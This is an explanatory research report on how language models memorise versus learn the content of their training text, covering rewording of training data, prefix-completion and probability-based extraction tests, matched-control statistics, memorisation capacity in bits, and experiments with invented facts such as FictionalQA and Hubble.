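# Memorisation and generalisation in language-model pretraining: what rewording the training text changes, and what tests can then show

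## Memorising a text and learning what it says

After training on a very large collection of text, a language model may be able to recite a document word for word. It may also be able to use what the document says, for instance by answering a question about it in different words. The two abilities often appear together, and a test that reuses the document's phrasing cannot distinguish them. Some developers and researchers therefore paraphrase the text, summarise it or break it down into structured facts before training, to keep the content but not the exact wording. This report calls all of these methods rewording.

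An invented sentence will do as the running example:

> The Ansley Bridge opened in 1931, after the engineer Ruth Pickard had replaced its timber piers with steel.

### How a model learns from a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) used in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) turn a simple word into one token and a name into a varying number of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The chance that it produces a particular passage is the product of the chances at each step, which *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the generation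 probability. Because this product shrinks quickly over many steps, a model that assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the correct token at each of fifty steps will write the whole passage only about once in 200 tries. At 99 per cent, it will do so in about six tries out of ten.

Training runs on a single score, the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

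loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold everything it has learned, to reduce the loss. Suppose the text so far ends "replaced its timber piers with". The model can give "steel" a high probability because it has stored that run of words or because it has stored the fact that Pickard put in steel piers, and the loss can fall by the same amount in both cases.

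Researchers can get some idea of whether a model is memorising its training text or learning what it says by computing the loss on related text kept out of training. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) does this with documents about made-up events. If the loss on the training documents approaches zero while the loss on the held-out documents rises, the model is fitting the exact texts. If both fall together, the model is learning something that also helps it predict the held-out documents.

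Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers train a model on an enormous and varied body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model, which later post-training refines for particular uses. In continued pretraining, a developer resumes next-token training of a base model on new documents, for example to teach it a specialist field. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used continued pretraining on 36 computer science papers, US appellate opinions and medical case reports, all too recent for the base model to have seen.

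An epoch is one pass through the training text. According to Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, most models were trained for a single epoch before 2024; since then, a shortage of good text has pushed developers to repeat it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text in small models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. Further epochs added less, and repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300.

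Those figures measure how well the models predicted unseen text. Repetition also makes verbatim recall more likely, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research. A developer who wants the benefit of a second pass over a text without this side effect can try rewording the text first.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, using a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A common form is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of items that a program marks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, recommends such benchmarks particularly where time or expertise is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluator. One such aim is to find out whether a right answer came from the wording of a text or from its content,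 which a count of correct answers does not show.

### Three kinds of memorisation

Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim, factual and stylistic memorisation. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a stretch of training text exactly. They test for it by giving the model the opening of a training document and checking whether it writes out the rest.

An exact match counts as verbatim memorisation only if the text was not simply easy to predict. A capable model can finish a stock phrase it has never read, and it will repeat nearly anything on request. When Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat passages after them, it copied passages from outside its training data just as often as passages from inside it. Other tests for memory of wording are subtler. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a suite of models for studying memorisation, trained a model on one sentence from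 a pair of paraphrases and then checked whether the model gave that sentence the higher probability.

Factual memorisation means that the model has learned what a training text says and can use it in other words. Stylistic memorisation means that the model has learned the text's form but not its facts. For example, a model trained on a whole gazetteer of bridges might write that "the Morley Bridge opened in 1928, after the engineer John Tranter had widened its stone arches", although no such bridge exists. Stylistic memorisation can still help on a test, because a model that has learned the gazetteer's patterns will guess a year in the right few decades.

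All three can occur at once in the same model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe verbatim memorisation as the strongest, and models very often learn facts and styles from documents they cannot reproduce word for word.

Factual memorisation is both memory and a form of generalisation. Reasoning alone can't establish that the Ansley Bridge opened in 1931, so a model has to store the date. But if the model gives that date in reply to a question that was not in its training text, it has generalised the stored fact to new wording.

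Other researchers use different terms for this distinction. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, call success on a paraphrased sentence "semantic generalization", while Allen-Zhu and Li use "memorization of knowledge" when a model can extract a fact flexibly. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several competing definitions for exact recall alone. The word "generalisation" is useful only if the writer specifies what the model generalises to, whether new wording, a new inference, new facts (such as those about a different bridge) or a new task.

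### Three rewordings and four tests

Someone preparing the bridge sentence for training could reword it in any of these ways:

- As a paraphrase: "Ruth Pickard, an engineer, swapped the wooden supports of the Ansley Bridge for steel ones, and in 1931 the crossing came into use."
- As a one-line summary: "Ansley Bridge: in use since 1931, on steel piers."
- As a list of facts: "Name: Ansley Bridge. Opened: 1931. Engineer: Ruth Pickard. Piers before her work: timber. Piers at opening: steel."

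The summary leaves out the engineer and the timber, so a model that learned about the bridge only from the summary could not name Pickard. The list keeps every fact, but only because its last entry includes "at opening". If it had "piers after her work" instead, the list would no longer give the order of events, so a reader could not tell what held the bridge up in 1932. The bridge's name and the date appear in every version because there is hardly any other way to write them.

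Four tests then ask for different things.

| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | "The Ansley Bridge opened in 1931, after the engineer" | "Ruth Pickard had replaced its timber piers with steel." |
| Fill a blank in the original wording | "The Ansley Bridge opened in 1931, after the engineer Ruth Pickard had replaced its timber piers with ___" | steel |
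| Answer a freshly worded question | "In what year could traffic first cross the Ansley Bridge?" | 1931 |
| Answer a question that needs an inference | "Were the piers of the Ansley Bridge timber in 1932?" | No |

A model that has stored only the sequence of words can complete the sentence and fill the blank, but it may fail the newly worded question. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a model that continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but cannot answer when asked which city he was born in. Conversely, a model that has learned all the facts about the Ansley Bridge might fail the completion test because it continues the opening words with some other true remark about the engineer.

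The blank is also a weak test because anyone who knows a little about bridges would guess steel. The 1932 question is harder because the model has to combine the order of events (new piers, then the opening) with the fact that 1932 comes after 1931. Still, random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right half the time, so an evaluator needs many such questions before the score is informative.

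Published experiments use similar tests. Chang and colleagues test a model on a sentence from the training passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that combines several sentences. Lee and colleagues use "factual" items, which stay close to the source's wording, and "inference" items, whose answers the source never states outright. Such labels can mislead, because a high score for factual recall may come from near-quotations.

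A wrong answer is weaker evidence about what a model has learned than a right one. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage from a model is no evidence that the passage was missing from its training data, because models memorise only some of their training data and output only some of what they memorise. The result also depends on the form of the test, since a model that cannot produce a fact unaided may still pick it out of a list of options.

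### Why rewording makes a right answer more telling

The case for rewording, as a matter of evidence, goes in four steps.

1. A model trains on the original bridge sentence. A tester then gives it the blank in the same wording, and it answers "steel".
2. That answer has two possible causes. The model may have stored the run of words, or it may have learned the fact. The score is the same.
3. A different model trains only on the paraphrase. It has never met the original run of words, so exact recall of the original largely drops out as a cause.
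4. If this model also fills the blank correctly, the answer is better evidence that it learned the content.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the same ambiguity in models trained on internet text. Such a model may answer a question about Lincoln's birthplace correctly because it learned the fact from a biography, or because its training text included that exact question and its answer.

The third step makes a right answer stronger evidence that a model has learned the facts. Suppose a model that has learned them answers 95 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If the questions share the training text's wording, a model that has stored only the words might also score 95 per cent, so a right answer would not help distinguish the two. If the training text was a rewording, the words-only model's score would fall towards the guessing rate of 25 per cent. At that rate, each right answer multiplies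 the odds that the model has learned the facts by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and five independent right answers multiply them by nearly 800. These figures are idealised. Names and dates survive rewording, so a words-only model could do better than guess by matching on them. If it scored 60 per cent, each right answer would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

The argument has two limits. The first is that the model is still recalling a fact. Rewording helps to show that it holds "1931" in a usable form, but gives no reason to think it could work out anything about a bridge it has never read about. A high score on freshly worded questions is evidence of knowledge, and citing it as evidence of reasoning claims too much.

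The other limit is practical. The third step assumes that the model saw only the rewording, but a training corpus may also hold copies that nobody reworded, such as a county history that quotes the sentence or a second website with the same page. A copy with a few words changed causes nearly the same problem, and Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as text that the model has seen. How much of the original survives has to be measured. Where copies do survive, either cause could again explain the result.

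### Rewording the training text is different from rewording the test

An evaluator who worries about recitation can reword the test questions. This takes little work and can be done on a finished model. It shows whether the model's success depends on familiar phrasing, but it doesn't change what the model has stored. Rewording the training text intervenes in the learning itself, and only someone who controls the corpus can do it.

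| | Test in the original wording | Test in fresh wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on the original** | A right answer may come from the words or from the content | A right answer points to the content |
| **Training on a rewording** | A right answer points to the content, if no copies of the original remain | A right answer points to the content, if the test does not echo the rewording |

The overlap that matters is between the test and the text the model actually read. A model can memorise a paraphrase verbatim as easily as any other sentence. If a model trained on the paraphrase above is asked when the crossing "came into use", a correct answer could again come either from memorising the wording or from learning the fact.

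Chang and colleagues varied the wording of both the training text and the test sentences. They inserted passages about fictional entities into the pretraining of an open model, OLMo, ten times each, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. With identical text, the model improved most on test sentences in the original wording. With paraphrases, the gap between those sentences and their paraphrased counterparts almost disappeared. The argument leads us to expect this result if varied wording makes the model depend less on any one version.

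Rewording a test does not rule out contamination, because the training data may already contain questions with the same content in other words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines data contamination as training on the same questions that evaluations use. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extend the idea to these reworded questions, or "semantic duplicates", which a search for matching text will usually miss.

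Rewording the training text can also go wrong by adding content. Lee and colleagues distinguish a paraphrase, which varies the language of a single account, from what they call an auxiliary view, which explains the same knowledge in another genre, such as a textbook passage or a question-and-answer page. A textbook version of the bridge sentence might add that no timber was left in the piers by 1932. A model that had read that version could pass the fourth test without making an inference.

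## How verbatim memorisation is measured

Most measurements of verbatim memorisation start from the prefix completion test, in which a model sees the opening of a training passage and has to produce the rest exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out a version that much later work has followed:

1. The tester takes a passage from the training data and splits it into a prefix and an ending, often of 50 tokens each.
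2. The model receives the prefix and nothing else.
3. The model writes as many tokens as the ending contains. It usually does so by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always leads to the same output.
4. The tester compares the output with the true ending. Only a match on every token counts.

Researchers call training text "extractable" if a prompt can make a model produce it. "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" gives the example of training data that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

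Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in Carlini and colleagues' data, which is longer than a typical English sentence. Testing the whole training set of their largest model would have taken over 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested samples. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of sampled passages that a model reproduced by about 19 percentage points.

The test requires every token to match, so it counts a near miss as a failure. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model Pythia 12B correctly produced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token ending. The model ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the original. With that one token corrected, the model would have finished the passage.

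### The probability of a whole continuation

A tester can avoid this by computing the ending's generation probability, the product of the chances at each step:

q(ending | prefix) = q(token 1 | prefix) × q(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × q(token n | prefix, tokens 1 to n−1)

A tester can calculate the probability that a model will generate the true ending of a passage without having it generate any text. The tester feeds in the prefix followed by the true ending and records the probability the model gives to each token of the ending. The loss is the average negative natural log of these probabilities over the ending's n tokens. If the model samples from its full set of probabilities, it will generate the ending with probability e^(−n × loss).

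How fast the product shrinks depends on the length of the ending and on how well the model predicts each token:

| Probability of each correct token | 10-token ending | 50-token ending | 100-token ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Doubling the length of the ending squares its probability. A long ending can therefore have a tiny probability even when the model predicts each token very well, since a probability of 0.5 for the right token is high when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

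In the Pythia example, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of generating the ending when it sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. An ending with generation probability q has a 1 − (1 − q)^k chance of appearing at least once in k independent tries, so this one would take about six tries on average, and 17 tries would give a 95 per cent chance. Hayes and colleagues also tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3 per cent of them from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, while sampling with enough tries could recover 9.04 per cent. Pythia 1B seemed to memorise more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

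### Why reproduction alone proves little

As well as stock phrases, a model can complete text it has never read if that text follows a template with one logical continuation. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes such sequences, which include increasing numbers and repeating phrases. A model that has learned the template can reproduce them perfectly. This happens more with code than with ordinary prose, where the typical case is a chapter index.

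Carlini and colleagues estimated how much this matters by giving their test passages to GPT-2, whose developers had trained it on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for a model of similar size that had trained on the collection the passages came from. What GPT-2 completed was largely number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. (Both rates are high because the sample deliberately over-represented text with many copies.)

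A test can also count text as memorised when the prompt supplies much of it. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target text and counts the text as memorised if the prompt makes the model produce it. Using Llama 2 13B and a slightly relaxed rule for success, the method found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. That prompt was 22 tokens long, one fewer than the remark, and contained several of the remark's own words.

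A model given a huge number of tries might also produce the right words by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested for this using emails that Pythia had not seen. With 500,000 tries, 4.4 per cent of the training emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 per cent of the unseen ones. The gap suggests memorisation rather than chance, but the unseen emails came from a spam collection. Spam may be harder or easier to predict than the Enron office mail in the training data, so part of the gap may not be due to memorisation.

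### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues turn such checks into a formal test, in which the scores of unseen texts decide how high a score has to be:

1. Choose the passages to test.
2. Choose control texts by the same rule, with the same source, format and length, but known not to have been in the training data. Text published after the model's training cutoff is the usual choice.
3. Fix the rate of false claims to tolerate, and the whole scoring procedure, before looking at any scores.
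4. Score every control. The score is normally the generation probability of its ending.
5. Set the threshold from those scores. With 5,000 controls and a tolerated rate of one in 1,000, it is the fifth-highest control score.
6. Score each test passage with the same kind of prompt and the same decoding, and claim memorisation only if its score is above the threshold.

The last two steps are equivalent to computing a conformal p-value, a measure that depends only on how the scores rank:

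p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls, and a tie counts against a claim of memorisation. The tester makes that claim when p is at most the tolerated rate.

Suppose the test passage is a gazetteer page containing the sentence about the Ansley Bridge, the controls are 19 pages added to the gazetteer after the model's training, and the tolerated false-positive rate is 5 per cent. The passage has a generation probability of 0.02, and the highest for any control is 0.004. No control scores as high as the passage, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 and the tester can claim memorisation. If one control had scored 0.03, p would be 2/20 = 0.10 and the tester could not make the claim. With only nine controls, p could never fall below 1/10, so no score would support a claim at 5 per cent.

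An unseen passage would be another text of the same kind as the controls, so it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking and would come top by chance one time in 20. Formulaic phrasing, or a prompt that gives the answer away, also raises the controls' scores, which raises the threshold.

This guarantee applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5 per cent should expect about 50 false claims. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the test passages. If the controls are harder to predict for some reason other than memory, the threshold will be too low and false claims will exceed the stated rate. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high and the tester will miss real cases. A developer running a rewording experiment can avoid much of this trouble by setting aside a random share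 of the documents before training, because those controls differ from the training documents only by chance.

### Wikipedia passages and books

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data, dated January 2021 to December 2023, and matched them with 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Every passage had a 50-token prefix.

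With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the last 10 tokens of 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the model reproduces endings it cannot have memorised, was 1.84 per cent. About 24 per cent of the apparent cases (1.84/7.54) would therefore be expected without memorisation, although the comparison cannot identify which ones. When the test used the last 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the endings, and the floor fell to 0.04 per cent. However, the 0.04 per cent figure came from a single control, which turned out to contain older text that the model had seen.

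Longer endings gave fewer matches but better evidence of memorisation. When the researchers scored passages by generation probability and tolerated about one false claim in 1,000, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to support a claim of memorisation, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they counted 1.06 per cent of the training passages as memorised at 10 tokens and 2.64 per cent at 50. A few bad controls can distort these estimates. Twelve of the 5,000 control passages contained text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the 50-token estimate at the strictest threshold from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

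A single book needs a different procedure, because there is no population of passages to sample and so no false-positive rate to control. The researchers paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 with a later book by the same author. They scored every 50-token stretch of both, removed from the later book any high-scoring passages that it had taken from older sources, and used its highest remaining score as the threshold. For instance, the control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. The thresholds for the 70-billion-parameter model, rounded up to a power of ten, were these:

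| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token, and no stretch of Dan Brown's later novel, the control, had a higher probability. A stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* at 10⁻¹⁵, or about 0.5 per token, would be at least a million times as probable as anything in the control. Because each threshold is based on one control book, a different control could move it by some orders of magnitude.

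A passage can exceed such a threshold even if nobody ever sees the model write it. If the passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, the model needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 per cent chance of producing it. At 1,000 tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the threshold and that someone could also obtain in a realistic number of tries. By their count, 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeds the threshold, but only 12.3 per cent could be obtained in 100,000 tries.

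### What a failed test leaves open

*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one stretch of it scored above the threshold. Scores below the threshold don't show whether the model stored little of the text's wording or stored wording that this kind of prompt does not bring out.

How much memorised text a test finds can depend heavily on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, given "3.14159", continued with the first 25 digits of pi. When the prompt gave the opening digits of e and then those of pi, the model got 824 digits right. Carlini and colleagues also found this effect on ordinary training text, where their largest model completed 33 per cent of the sampled passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 per cent after a 450-token one.

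If a model trained on paraphrases cannot complete the original sentences, it might still complete some of them when given a longer prefix. Running the same test, with the same prompts, on a second model trained on the originals and comparing the two completion rates is more informative than the first model's result alone.

### Counting memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to defining memorisation by what a model can output, because a model may output a text either from memory or by predicting it well. They instead measure how much the model helps to compress the text. As *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) explains, an encoder that uses a model's predictions can store a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives it, so a text the model predicts better takes fewer bits.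 A text with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, takes about 10 bits.

Some of that saving comes from general ability. One of their examples is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer, which a model that can do arithmetic would predict without remembering the text. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a reference model to stand for general knowledge of such text, and count only what the trained model adds:

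unintended memorisation = −log₂ p_ref(x) − [−log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x))]

Suppose the bridge sentence takes 200 bits to store without any model, 60 with the reference model and 20 with the trained model. The trained model saves 180 bits. The 40 bits it saves beyond the reference model are unintended memorisation, and the other 140 are generalisation, in this case to other text from the same source. If the sentence took 70 bits with the trained model, more than with the reference model, the unintended memorisation would be zero.

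Unintended memorisation in this sense is broader than verbatim memorisation. A model that has learned the date 1931 will predict it better in any wording, and the bits this saves count as unintended memorisation if the reference model has not learned the date. The split therefore depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, the researchers used either a model of the same size trained on their whole dataset or a stronger one that might be much larger.

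They also estimated how much a model can hold by training GPT-style models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, which offer nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

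The figure is specific to that set-up. With the same approach, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for its own models in a version of the experiment with random labels. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest of these figures, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model could not have stored most of its training text word for word.

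### Does extraction still count as evidence?

Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token sequences of ordinary web text and ran a prefix completion test on the training sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, the completion rate on training sequences fell until it almost equalled the rate on unseen ones. The researchers conclude that, at that point, generalisation explains all the successful extraction.

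Cooper and colleagues dispute the wider inference that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Their main objection is that the training data may have held near-copies of the supposedly unseen text, so completing it correctly could itself be memorisation. They raise the same objection to experiments in which models complete passages whose exact copies researchers had removed. They also argue that a negative result under one procedure is not evidence against a claim that another procedure supports with proper controls.

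The point about near-copies is fair, but its importance is hard to judge. Morris and colleagues chose a dataset that was already largely free of duplicates, then removed the 1 to 2 per cent of sequences that became identical when cut to 64 tokens. They do not describe searching for sequences that differ by a few words, and Cooper and colleagues do not show how many such sequences there were.

The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. When a model reproduces training text and unseen text at equal rates, a matched comparison gives no evidence of memorisation. The equal rates were found with training text that had no exact repeats, whereas real corpora contain many copies of some passages, and models reproduce those far more often. Average rates can also hide individual memorised sequences. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more text than it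 could store, and it could still reproduce one whole Japanese sequence from a single token. The sequences it had memorised most strongly tended to be those with the rarest words.

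## Experiments with invented facts: does knowing the words mean knowing the facts?

If the Ansley Bridge were real, it would be very hard to tell where a model had learned its opening date. The date could have come from the gazetteer sentence, a tourist website, or a list of bridges among trillions of tokens, and nobody can reliably count every mention of a fact in a corpus that size. With an invented bridge, a researcher can write the only documents that mention it and control how often each one appears in training. If the model then gives a date it could not have guessed, it must have learned it from those documents.

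This method is now common. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) spreads the facts about each invented entity over 200 to 300 very short documents per language, in styles such as forum replies and advertisements. It then tests knowledge of those facts with separately written questions. Two earlier projects are the most relevant to the difference between knowing the words and knowing the facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained existing models further on text about invented events. The *Hubble* team trained models from scratch and controlled how often each inserted text appeared.

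### How FictionalQA works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write the material in four stages:

1. One hundred events, each described in a short paragraph. The prompt supplied a year and some random words, and ruled out science-fiction staples such as time travel.
2. A fact sheet for each event, listing its people and organisations, places, dates, main happenings and the reasons for them.
3. Fifteen documents per event, written from the fact sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
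4. Five questions per document, 7,500 in all, with short answers. One asks for the entrepreneur behind some AI-driven ice cream carts (Lila Sorvino).

GPT-4o then tried to answer every question without seeing the documents. The researchers dropped the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036. They turned these into multiple-choice questions with four options.

The models were Llama and Gemma base models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, 5 per cent of the samples in each training batch were fiction and the rest were ordinary web text. At 50 and 100 per cent fiction, the models seemed to go straight to memorising the fiction verbatim. None of the models trained on the questions. A control run on web text alone showed no improvement on the questions, so the gains in the other runs came from the fiction.

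The researchers held documents out of training in three ways, which differ in what a held-out document has in common with the training documents:

| Split | Held out of training | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| By document | One document in each style for every event | The wording |
| By style | Every document in one style, such as news | The wording and the genre |
| By event | Every document about a third of the events | The wording and the facts |

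Suppose one of the events is the opening of the Ansley Bridge. In the document split, a model trains on four news articles about the bridge, and the researchers measure its loss on a fifth. In the style split, it trains on the blog posts and encyclopedia entries but no news articles. In the event split, it trains only on documents about other events. If its loss on the bridge articles still falls, it has learned something other than the facts about the bridge, such as how GPT-4o writes a news story or the kinds of names GPT-4o invents.

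### Learning before recitation

The researchers first checked that the documents were suitable for measuring verbatim memorisation. Before training, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of almost none of them. As training passes were repeated, the models completed more of the training documents but still almost none of the held-out documents.

Loss on the held-out documents at first fell along with the training loss, then rose as the models fitted the exact training texts. This fall came within about 500 training steps and fewer than five passes over the documents, well before the strongest models could recite all the endings. A model can therefore learn a good deal that transfers to new documents before it can recite the training documents.

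Held-out loss reached a lower minimum in the document split than in the event split, as one would expect if the models were learning facts as well as style. But the difference was small. Loss is an insensitive measure of factual learning here, because most tokens in a news article convey no specific fact about the event.

The researchers also trained models on the fact sheets alone, using two-thirds of the events. Training loss fell to near zero almost at once, while held-out loss fell little or not at all. These models had memorised most of the sheets, yet they improved least on the questions. Training on the varied documents worked better, even when the researchers left out all the news articles or all the blog posts. This is surprising at first, since a fact sheet states the facts more plainly than a blog post.

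The comparison is confounded because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents. About six of the 128 sequences in each batch were fiction, whatever the split. If each text filled one sequence, 500 steps would supply about 3,200 texts, enough for about three passes over the roughly 1,000 documents in the event split or nearly 50 passes over the 66 fact sheets. Each event would have appeared about equally often in both runs, but in one run it was covered by fifteen different documents, repeated about three times each, and in the other by a single sheet repeated almost fifty times. The poor result could come from the list format, the repetition or both. Training on fifteen differently worded fact sheets per event would help to separate the two effects.

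*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives some evidence that repetition is why models struggle to use facts they were trained on. It compares models trained repeatedly on the same sentence about a fact with models trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of it. Repetition left a large accuracy gap on questions that required the model to apply the fact or combine it with others, and varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 to 4 points. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts helped even when the training included no examples of applying the fact.

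### Better scores on events the models never read about

The event split also produced an awkward result. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice questions:

| Questions about | Number | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

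The model improved almost as much on events that were not in its training text. The gains differed by half a point, well within the sampling error of about 1.7 points if the questions are independent. Without the held-out events, the 13-point rise would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned the facts.

Among the questions the model first got wrong, it learned to answer 34.6 per cent of those whose answer appeared in the source document, but only 12.4 per cent of the others. This difference is not good evidence of recall, because it was nearly as large for the held-out events, whose documents the model had never seen (32.0 and 12.1 per cent).

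Part of the explanation is how the researchers made the wrong options. They took them from the answers to other questions, using a smaller model to pick those that best matched the right answer in grammatical form. As a result, the phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, and before training the model often ranked it first. In 26 per cent of the training-event questions that the model learned to answer, and 30 per cent of the held-out ones, it had chosen that phrase before training. A model can learn to avoid an odd phrase without learning anything about the event. However, the gains remained similar when the researchers left those cases out, so this does not fully explain them.

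Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned mainly from general patterns in the fiction and less from individual facts. They looked for these patterns but found no unusual overlap in words or names between the training and held-out questions that the model had learned to answer. Much of the gain was probably what this report calls stylistic memorisation.

The models may still have learned some facts. Some questions have options that are nearly synonyms, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", so a model that knows the answer can still be marked wrong. The researchers suggest that such questions help to explain why even the largest models levelled off at around 50 per cent. Scores also rose more when the training documents covered every event, which suggests that the facts made some difference. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure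 what a model could say without the options, because *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recognition and unaided recall emerge at different points in training.

Other tests with invented facts have not had this problem. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on questions with ten possible answers. The model's error rate was close to the 90 per cent expected from random guessing when the questions were about entities whose facts the researchers had never inserted. It made more errors on the inserted facts as their number grew, and it began to fail on reworded questions at a smaller number of facts than on direct ones.

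### Hubble: inserting text at random

The *Hubble* suite has eight core models. They have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, and for each combination there is one model with inserted text and one without. The inserts are of several kinds:

- passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles
- one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases
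- biographies, some invented from a template and some taken from European court records
- chat logs
- items from published tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects

The researchers chose at random how often each item would appear, from zero to 256 times. Together the inserts made up 0.08 per cent of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent in the larger. To keep the counts accurate, they searched the web text for copies of the longer inserts and removed 7,540 matching documents. If a short test item already appeared in the web text, they dropped the item instead.

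Much of this material is real, so a model could have learned some of the facts elsewhere. But because the researchers randomly assigned how many times to insert each item, the items inserted zero times differ from the rest only by chance and serve as a control. If a model does better on the items inserted 64 times than on the control items, the insertions are the likely reason.

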